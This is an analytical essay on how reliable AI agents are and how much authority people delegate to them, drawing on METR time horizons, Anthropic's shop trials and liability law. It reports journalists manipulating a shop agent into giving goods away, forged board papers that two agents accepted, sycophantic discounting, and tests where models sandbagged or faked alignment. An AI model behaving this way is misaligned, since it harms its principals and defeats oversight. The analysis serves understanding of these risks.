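Mathematics is close to the ideal case, because a computer can check every line of a formal proof and a failed attempt does no damage. OpenAI's agents could therefore make any number of mistakes while working on their Navier–Stokes result and still produce a proof people could trust. Few commercial tasks can be checked this way.

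### Tasks of 27 hours, half the time

METR's main measure of how long a chain of tasks an agent can manage is its time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. Agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating their success rate to task length. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

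*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's most recent results. Public models now reach 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

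METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This is evidence against the simplest compounding argument, because under the formula pⁿ any error ends the job, whereas part of the improvement came from agents recovering from errors.

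The growth rate of agents' time horizons is much better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the human times were wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so not every correction lowers the estimates.

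Long tasks are the hardest to measure, because few people have done them under timed conditions. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its set that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. A few tasks can also change a model's result considerably. The 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours on the full set and just over 7 hours without the tasks that METR had made public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at the optimisation problems among them.

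The same proportional increase in time horizon may not represent the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. The growth in time horizons since March 2025 has taken place in that range, so the flat stretch below it cannot explain that growth.

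### What happens at higher success rates

Few principals would delegate a task with an even chance of failing, at least if they couldn't check the result. The 50% horizon therefore has to be converted into a horizon for a higher success rate, and that conversion depends on how the failure rate changes with task length.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), suggested a simple model in which an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error for every hour the task would take a human. It applies the compounding argument to hours instead of steps. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the agent's success rate on a task of t hours is 0.5 raised to the power t/27. The agent would then reach 80% success on tasks of about 8.7 hours, 95% on tasks of 2 hours, and 99% on tasks of 24 minutes.

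METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than this model predicts. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so a constant failure rate would give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR's evaluation found 25 minutes. The gap was wider for Opus 4.6, with a predicted 80% horizon of 3.9 hours and a measured one of a little over one hour.

The lower figures partly reflect METR's choice of curve, which shifts to fit occasional failures on very easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable curves also raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. But agents sometimes fail very easy tasks, and an agent economy would consist largely of short tasks. For a shopping assistant that handles hundreds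 of small orders, how often it fails at a two-minute purchase matters more than whether it could complete a 27-hour task.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. METR expects the horizon at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed very similar trends. That is a reasonable guess, but the current length of the 99% horizon is still unknown.

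OpenAI's use of agents offers a test of the compounding model outside METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish its researchers' tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rates for longer tasks rose sharply between March and October.

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
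|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If agents failed at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. October's 46% success rate would fall to 21% for tasks twice as long, and March's 23% to 5%. The actual rates for the longer tasks were 35% and 13%. Success therefore falls more slowly with length than the compounding argument implies, probably because the tasks differ in kind and an agent that can do the first few hours of a job can often do the rest.

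If the difficulty lies in the kind of task rather than its length, splitting the work into smaller pieces is not enough to make an agent dependable.

### Clean tasks and ordinary work

At OpenAI, agents' success rate varies widely with the kind of task. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that delivers a model's answers to users. Both are technical jobs at a company whose staff know its agents well. An average success rate for "AI research", let alone for "office work", would hide this difference.

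METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can usually score the result. The people whose times METR records know little about the surrounding project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. An employee who has worked on a system for years might finish in an hour what takes a newcomer a day. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does. It also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

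The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them, drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to the article, this is because reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, works best where a computer can confirm success at once. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless report that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

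Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capability, but none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. That standard is demanding, since a draft can save a colleague three hours and still fall short of it. But it is the right standard for unchecked work, because nobody would be there to finish the draft.

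### Measuring reliability itself

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how predictable their failures are. One might get the same half of its tasks right every time, while the other succeeds or fails at random on each task. A principal can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but can never rely on the second without checking its work.

Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering to separate the qualities that an average hides. They define four:

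- Consistency: whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions.
- Robustness: whether it copes with changed conditions or fails abruptly.
- Predictability: whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail.
- Safety: how severe the consequences are when it does fail.

An agent that books flights can fail in several ways, and an accuracy score would count each as one failure. The agent is inconsistent if the same request produces a good booking on Monday and a bad one on Tuesday. It lacks robustness if it breaks down when the airline redesigns its website. It is unpredictable, in the researchers' sense, if it reports a doubtful booking as certain, and it is unsafe if its typical mistake is to buy forty non-refundable tickets.

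The researchers turned the four qualities into twelve measures and applied them to 14 models on two sets of tasks. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This is compatible with METR's original paper, which attributed longer horizons largely to greater reliability, because METR used the word to mean that agents fail less often during a task. Rabanser and colleagues ask whether the remaining failures are repeatable, foreseeable and mild, and an agent can get much better at finishing tasks without improving in any of these ways.

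Predictability may be the most valuable of the four for delegation. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always passed a third and always failed another third. If the agent could tell which tasks were which, it could do the first group alone and return the second. Otherwise, the principal has to check everything, including the tasks the agent always passes.

### An agent in charge of a shop

Running a business tests an agent for longer than most benchmarks, which end when the task does. The agent has to keep its affairs in order for weeks, while its earlier prices and promises still apply. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, which they called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers and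 answered customers on Anthropic's messaging system, while Andon Labs staff did the physical work.

According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the AI agent Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order harmful goods, but it lost money. It turned down an offer of $100 for a $15 pack of soft drinks. It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When employees began ordering tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. It also offered employees a 25% discount, although nearly all its customers were employees. When somebody pointed this out, it agreed that the discount made little sense, but it was offering discounts again within days.

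Around 1 April, the agent running the shop also claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blazer and tie. The shop was very small, so little money was at stake. Its net worth fell from around $1,000 to below $800 over about a month.

The shop's losses look connected, unlike the random, independent errors in the compounding argument. An error one day often made an error the next day more likely. Most of the losses came from a general readiness to please customers, which affected one decision after another in the same direction. A discount also stayed in force after the conversation that produced it.

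A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and gave Claudius better tools. It could see what each item had cost, keep records of customers and suppliers, and search for prices more effectively. Anthropic also made it follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before answering a request. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. A separate agent that designed and sold merchandise did well.

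Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic created an agent called Seymour Cash to act as chief executive and keep Claudius to its targets. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds and store credits rose. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about eternal transcendence. The manager ran on the same kind of model as the shopkeeper and tended to be agreeable in much the same way, so c in the formula was low for the errors Claudius tended to make. A rule requiring Claudius to look up the cost before quoting a price, by contrast, worked with every customer.

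Joanna Stern's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine. It Lost Hundreds of Dollars* (December 2025) describes a harder test, which took place in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal in late 2025. Journalists set out to manipulate the agent, and one persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. The agent made everything free. It also bought a PlayStation 5 as a promotion and gave it away, and ordered a live fish.

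Andon Labs then installed a newer version with Seymour Cash in charge, which restored prices for a while. A reporter produced forged documents in which the shop's board suspended Seymour's authority. The two agents accepted them, and everything became free again. The shop ended with a loss of more than $1,000.

Anthropic treated the newsroom trial as a way to find weaknesses, and journalists trying to break a shop are not typical customers. But an open agent economy would attract people with stronger motives than the journalists had, and they could try the same trick on thousands of agents. The trials also used models from 2025, and the longest time horizon has grown from about an hour when the first shop opened to 27 hours. Longer horizons would help with planning and bookkeeping, but not necessarily with recognising a forged board resolution, a short task that Claudius failed.

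### Do teams of agents reduce errors or multiply them?

Seymour Cash was one example of a team that failed to correct itself. The broadest controlled comparison of single agents with teams is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google, MIT and other institutions. In the four kinds of team it tested, agents either worked independently and pooled their answers, worked under a central coordinator, discussed the problem as equals, or combined the last two arrangements. The researchers tested 180 combinations of team, model and task, and kept the tools, instructions and amount of computing the same so that a team could not do better merely by using more computing.

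The result depended on whether the work could be divided. On financial analysis, where agents can examine revenue, costs and market data separately, teams with a central coordinator performed about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step changes what is possible next, every kind of team performed 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Agents on that task used much of a fixed budget to communicate, which left less for reasoning. Teams also tended to bring little or no benefit once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks.

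In the study's best-known result, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, while teams with a coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. These figures are better read as a sign of how far mistakes spread when nobody is responsible for catching them. They cannot be ratios of final failure rates, because single agents already failed on a large share of the tasks, and 17.2 times that share would exceed 100%. The coordinator reduced the spread by inspecting the other agents' work before using it, so it played the role of the checker in the formula.

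All the agents in that study worked for one principal towards one goal. Agents that bargain on behalf of different people have reasons to hide their own mistakes or exploit each other's. The Navier–Stokes agents had both a shared goal and a checkable proof, which are about the best conditions a team could have.

### The sceptic's case and the trend

Screenshots of METR's chart circulate widely, often, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, with the implication that models may soon replace a large proportion of human knowledge workers. Naam's widely read *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) attacks such interpretations, comparing forecasts extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about agents at work inside their own companies. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon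 and 41 times as long as Google's, and he says the gap is growing.

For 1 September 2026, Naam's central estimate of OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, while his extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times as long. If this estimate is right, OpenAI's researchers can give an agent about 12 minutes' work and expect to step in about one time in five, which is far from letting agents run a supply chain unchecked.

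Part of the gap comes from Naam's extrapolation rather than from METR's tests. Naam converts scores on Epoch's general capability index into time horizons. METR's own measurement, published in November, was 27 hours at 50% success. That implies about 8.7 hours at 80% success if the failure rate is constant, or roughly 2.5 hours if the ratio between the two horizons is the same as it was for Opus 4.6. Those figures are still about 43 and 12 times as long as 12 minutes, so the difference between clean tasks and ordinary work remains very large.

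One reply is that the current success rate matters less than how fast it is rising. In seven months, OpenAI's success rate doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled on four-to-eight-hour tasks, and these were real assignments rather than benchmark problems. Fitting METR's curve to the four percentages in the table above gives a 50% horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. At that rate the horizon doubles about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still very fast.

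The same calculation at 80% success supports Naam. It puts the horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, so it hardly changed and is close to Naam's 12 minutes. This is weak evidence, because it rests on four rounded percentages and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of tasks those percentages describe. If the result is right, agents at OpenAI are rapidly becoming able to do longer tasks some of the time, while the length of task they do dependably is growing much more slowly. On METR's cleaner tasks, the two horizons have grown at similar rates.

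Agents may fail partly because some of the work researchers give them is impossible, or too vague for anyone to finish without asking a question. If 15% of requests are like that, no agent can complete more than 85% of them, and its 80% horizon will stay short however capable it becomes. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve. Naam discusses the objection about impossible tasks, but we can't tell from the published percentages whether the limit lies in the agents or the requests. The distinction matters less to a principal who wants to stop checking than to a forecaster, because an agent that can't recognise an impossible request will still return something that looks finished.

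How soon unchecked work becomes practical depends heavily on the shape of the curve. With a constant failure rate, an agent that now succeeds 99% of the time on 24-minute tasks would need about six doublings to do as well on 27-hour tasks. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take 22 months. If the curve is as flat as METR's fit for Opus 4.6, reaching 99% on 27-hour tasks would take more than eleven doublings, or well over three years. And if the 80% horizon on ordinary work is growing as slowly as OpenAI's percentages suggest, the growth rate of METR's 50% horizon is the wrong one to use for these estimates.

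## How much authority will people and firms hand over?

An AI agent can spend only what somebody lets it spend, however reliable it is. Economists study the decision to delegate as the principal–agent problem, mostly for human agents such as estate agents and fund managers. The principal, who delegates the task, gains time, speed or skill, but the agent may misread the goal, serve someone else's interests, or make mistakes that nobody notices.

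### When is it worth delegating?

In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, economists at MIT, Harvard and Boston University, argue that people will want AI agents for much the same reasons as they want human ones. The agent's time may cost less than the principal's, the agent may be better at the job, or the principal may want to stay anonymous, as Disney did when it bought the land for Walt Disney World. People don't value an agent's work, such as compiling a list of gas grill prices, for its own sake. They value it only for improving the result or saving them effort, so they will sometimes use an agent that chooses worse than they would because it saves them enough effort.

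Delegating to an agent is worthwhile when the value of the time saved, minus the cost of instructing and checking the agent, exceeds the loss from its poorer choices. Suppose a shopper values her time at $25 an hour and would need an hour to choose a kettle. Instructing the agent takes about $2 of her time, and the kettle it picks is worth $8 less to her than the one she would have chosen. She should delegate, because she saves $23 of time and loses only $8. If she is buying a $400,000 house, an agent might save her 100 hours, worth $2,500. But if the house it picks is worth even 1% less to her, she loses $4,000.

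Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to spread first in markets that already use human intermediaries, such as property, recruitment and investment. They also expect people to delegate more readily when their preferences are simple. These predictions conflict in the housing market. A seller mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about schools, commuting time, light, noise and much else, so sellers may delegate to AI agents well before buyers do.

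### Instructions in instalments

In the textbook principal-agent problem, the principal knows what they want but the agent would rather do something else, so the principal ties the agent's pay to results. This remedy does little when the agent is software. Shahidi and colleagues note that AI agents get no satisfaction from money, and Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents, unlike most people, need not dislike work. A commission could still motivate the company that supplies the agent.

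Hadfield and Koh compare an agent's instructions to a contract, which can never cover every situation. In one of their examples, an agent is given $100,000 and told to turn it into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The order doesn't cover fake reviews or late suppliers. A human manager would have some idea of what the owner would tolerate, but the agent has to infer it. Shahidi and colleagues add that an agent can misinterpret the preferences people state, and that people often can't state them in full. For example, nobody could rank the whole Netflix catalogue.

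Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with its models, provides some evidence on how people cope when using Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 5% of interruptions changed the requirements mid-task. When the agent stopped by itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time and to clarify a vague or incomplete request 13% of the time. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

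So these users gave instructions in stages, as they saw from the work what they had left out, rather than writing complete instructions and leaving. A shopper who signs a mandate on Sunday for a purchase on Tuesday has to do without most of that conversation. This may not matter for a particular pair of trainers, but it would matter a good deal for a holiday.

### Whose agent is it?

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which the user controls and takes from site to site, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its customers. The platform's agent usually works better on that platform because it can use internal data and tools. But it may steer customers towards whatever the platform prefers to sell, or fail to consider what other shops offer.

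Paying for an independent agent does not remove the problem entirely, and many people will not pay. Shahidi and colleagues think suppliers may give agents away and earn money from advertising, or bundle them with phones and delivery services, because copying software costs almost nothing. Suppliers that rely on advertising would have a reason to design agents that please advertisers.

Outsiders can also turn a loyal agent against its principal. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, discuss the "confused deputy", an agent with valid credentials that is tricked into misusing them. The newsroom vending machine that accepted forged board papers was an example. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although in controlled tests some models have deliberately underperformed or pretended to share their trainers' aims.

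### From a search to an open budget

"Letting an agent shop" can mean anything from asking it for a list of links to giving it control of a bank account. The four degrees of authority below differ in how many of the agent's mistakes the principal can still catch.

| Authority | What the agent decides | What the principal can still catch |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Where to look and what to show | Bad options on the list, but not good ones that are missing |
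| Recommendation | Which option comes first | A poor choice, if the principal compares it with others |
| Purchase within a limit | The item, the seller and the moment | A poor choice, but only after paying |
| Open budget | What to buy at all, and whom to hire | The overall result, perhaps months later |

An AI system has some power even if it only makes recommendations. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which people make every final purchase themselves, but an AI system lowers a monopolist's price by being selective about what it recommends. Consumers gain in that model, but a platform's own agent could use the same power to keep prices up.

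Spending limits contain the damage from each purchase, but the damage can add up. An agent that may spend $200 at a time and buys something every week can waste more than $10,000 a year without breaking its limit. Tomašev and colleagues would rather match an agent's authority to how easily someone can check and undo its actions. An agent could draft an email freely, for example, but sending one or making a financial trade would require stricter controls. An agent with an open budget may also pick other agents and pass tasks to them, so the principal no longer chooses who does the work.

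An agent with any of these powers also has to know when to ask its principal. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in which the best arrangement was close to letting the AI system decide alone whenever it was confident enough and leaving the rest to people. Purchases complicate this because the stakes vary. If a wrong choice wastes the whole sum, an agent that is 99% sure of its choice risks an average of 20 cents on a $20 order and $200 on a $20,000 order. If answering a question takes $2 worth of the principal's time, the agent should ask about the large order but not the small one, even though it is equally sure of both.

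### What users actually allow

Anthropic's study measures what people permit in practice, rather than what they say in surveys. By default, Claude Code users have to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops).

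Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That is probably right, but a higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes, because people who approve each step can refuse a bad one without interrupting. The heavy users are also unusual. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had presumably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions, which would raise the approval rate even if nobody's trust had grown.

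The study also covers agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. In a sample of 998,481 actions, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person. Only 0.8% looked irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

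These figures are a weak guide to an economy of buying and selling. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, while e-commerce and finance accounted for at most a few percent each. The sample counts individual actions, so a coding job with hundreds of small edits counts for far more than a single purchase. One group of agents appeared to be trading cryptocurrency on its own, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Claude itself classified the actions, and the data end in early 2026, before the strongest current models appeared.

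Anthropic thinks models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, while 99.9% of turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 42 minutes. The company acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because a time horizon doesn't measure how long a model runs. Part of the gap may also be sensible caution, since the agent fails half the time on tasks of that length. Anthropic's figures for its own staff are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

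Delegation inside the company has since gone much further. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. The case is also unusually favourable, because the company built the agent, knows how it tends to behave, and bears the consequences of its mistakes itself. Outside such firms, agents spend only tiny amounts of money. Hodge's estimate of what genuine agents spend through x402 covers only one payment method, but it gives little sign that people are handing over open-ended budgets.

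### Passing authority down a chain

An agent that hires another agent has to delegate in turn. Suppose a traveller gives her assistant, A, $2,000 for a trip. A asks a booking agent, B, to find a hotel, and B asks a third agent, C, to pay the deposit. Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for such a chain, most of which adapt what firms already do with subcontractors.

Each agent should pass on less authority than it has. Agent A might let B spend $900 on a hotel and nothing else, and B might let C pay one deposit of $200 to one named hotel. An attacker who took control of C could then lose the traveller $200 rather than $2,000. Before handing over a task, an agent should also break it into pieces small enough for someone to check. That works for the price and the dates but less well for whether the traveller will like the hotel, which remains a matter of taste however small the pieces are.

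A has no contract with C, so B would monitor C and send A a signed report. If C books the wrong week, A claims against B and B claims against C. Tomašev and colleagues add "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept responsibility for everything further down or stop and ask the person for new authority. Accepting responsibility is useful only if someone behind the agent can pay. Stopping takes time, and if it happens often, people start approving requests without reading them, which the researchers also warn about.

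B would have to pay for C's failure, so it has a reason to report that C succeeded. The proposed remedy is for a trusted third party to certify how B monitors others. Agents would also put down deposits that they lose if a dispute goes against them. A mistake discovered after the dispute period would damage only the agent's reputation, and the ratings that Xiong and colleagues examined would be a poor way to record it. Tomašev and colleagues accept that below a certain size, a task is worth less than the checks cost. That is certainly true of a two-cent purchase of data, so a chain of small payments would run mostly without these checks.

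### Who answers for a mistake?

Under ordinary agency law, as Hadfield and Koh summarise it, a principal is liable for what an agent does within its actual or apparent authority. Actual authority is what the principal permitted, and apparent authority is what the other side could reasonably believe the principal had permitted. Mandates are useful because they let both sides look up an agent's authority. If an assistant with a signed mandate to spend up to €250 on trainers orders a €2,500 watch, a shop that can read the mandate would struggle to argue that the order looked authorised.

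They are less useful when the instructions are broad, because almost any purchase could fall within an order to make $1 million. Hadfield and Koh note that the law rarely holds people responsible for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent, and that even strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, has developed exceptions for unforeseeable events. The more freedom an agent has, the easier it is for its user and its maker to say they could not have foreseen the mistake. Shahidi and colleagues describe the division of responsibility between user and maker as contested. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive now covers software and its later updates, which gives injured people a clearer way to seek compensation from the maker.

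A court also has to know whose agent it was before it can hold anyone responsible. States register companies partly so that others can sue them, but no comparable system exists for agents. Hadfield and Koh consider requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to an accountable person or firm. Today's public registers seldom link a paying address even to a named agent, let alone to such a person or firm.

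Hadfield and Koh discuss the alternative of making agents legal persons, like companies, so that people could sue the agent itself. The agent would then need assets that a court could seize. If an agent with $40 caused a loss of $4,000, the victim would recover 1%. Unless agents were required to hold enough assets, legal personhood would give their owners an easy way to avoid paying.

### Can a shop turn an agent away?

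An agent also needs the consent of whoever it deals with, and Amazon has been trying to withhold it. In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

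On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled that order. It was the first such court to consider how the anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission. Amazon argued that the assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so its actions were Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address. Judge Smith wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user had accessed Amazon with the tool's help, and Perplexity's servers had never contacted Amazon's directly.

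The reasoning depends on Comet running on the user's own machine. A court might rule differently on an agent that connects to a shop from its supplier's servers. The judges decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, and Smith noted that there was little or no case law on responsibility for AI agents. The same court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

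But the ruling did not oblige Amazon to serve agents. Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. On 21 September, Amazon also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Muse users saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon's new approach fits the ruling rather well, because if the customer is the one who enters the store, the customer's promises to Amazon apply.

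Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of the store. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also has a commercial interest, because it launched its own agents in 2025, and an outside agent that ignores advertising and compares prices elsewhere would cost it money. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, write that platforms pay to collect and secure the data that agents use, but that their restrictions can also look like an attempt to shut out competitors. Charging agents for access is a possible compromise, and the internet company Cloudflare already lets websites do so.

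Blocking outside agents may redirect delegation more than reduce it. A customer who cannot send Muse to Amazon can still use Amazon's own agent, but would then rely on the seller's software to choose what to buy. That could lead to a lot of automated shopping with hardly any bargaining between buyers' agents and sellers' agents.

### Will competition force the issue?

Unclear liability and ordinary distrust could lead people and firms to delegate far less than agents are able to do. The usual reply is that a firm that still checks its agents' work will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, so it will have to stop checking or lose customers. Critch's production web depends on this pressure, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents in competitive markets may skip costly safety checks for the same reason. They recommend mandatory checks for financial transactions and health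 data. Neither Critch nor Tomašev and colleagues offer data on how strong the pressure is.

The competitive pressure to delegate without review depends partly on liability rules. Suppose a firm spends $2 to review each order its agent places, the agent gets one order in 100 badly wrong, and review would catch every such error. If each error costs the firm $150, skipping review saves $2 an order and loses $1.50 on average, so a careless firm can undercut a careful rival by 50 cents. If each error costs the firm $300, skipping review loses $3 on average, and the careful firm has the advantage. But if customers bear the loss and cannot tell the firms apart, the careless firm saves the full $2 however much damage its agent does. The pressure is therefore strongest where nobody can make firms pay for their agents' errors. It also grows as agents improve, because review becomes less worthwhile.

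Some evidence suggests that distrust fades with use. Automatic approval in Claude Code is about twice as common among heavy users as among new ones, though some of the difference comes from which users stay. But most of those users were editing code, where they can usually undo a mistake and seldom owe anyone compensation for it. Payments lack both protections, so the same people might take much longer to start approving them automatically.

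Rivalry forcing AI companies to delegate could explain the jump from under 1% to 26% at Anthropic, but so could agents becoming good enough to do the work. If rivalry were the cause, firms would hand over tasks too early and have to rescue more of them. In Anthropic's internal figures for late 2025, success rose while interventions fell, which fits improving agents better than competitive pressure. However, the company was measuring its own product, and figures from 2025 cannot establish why delegation grew so quickly in 2026.

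## What happens when many agents trade with one another?

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Each agent could spend $100 and close deals without asking its owner. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the experiment, which is probably the closest anyone has come to Tomašev and colleagues' holiday flat example, because agents for different people bargained over things those people really owned or wanted.

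### A staff marketplace

Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted listings and made each other offers on Slack, the company's messaging system. They agreed on 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees met to hand over the goods, and 46% said they would pay for a service like this.

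Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same employees and belongings, but only one copy's results counted. In two copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. The employees did not know this.

People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The mean price was $20.05, so the stronger model was worth 12% or 13% on a typical deal. One broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller and $65 when Opus sold it to the same person. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the average gap may come from Opus agents finding better opportunities rather than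 bargaining better.

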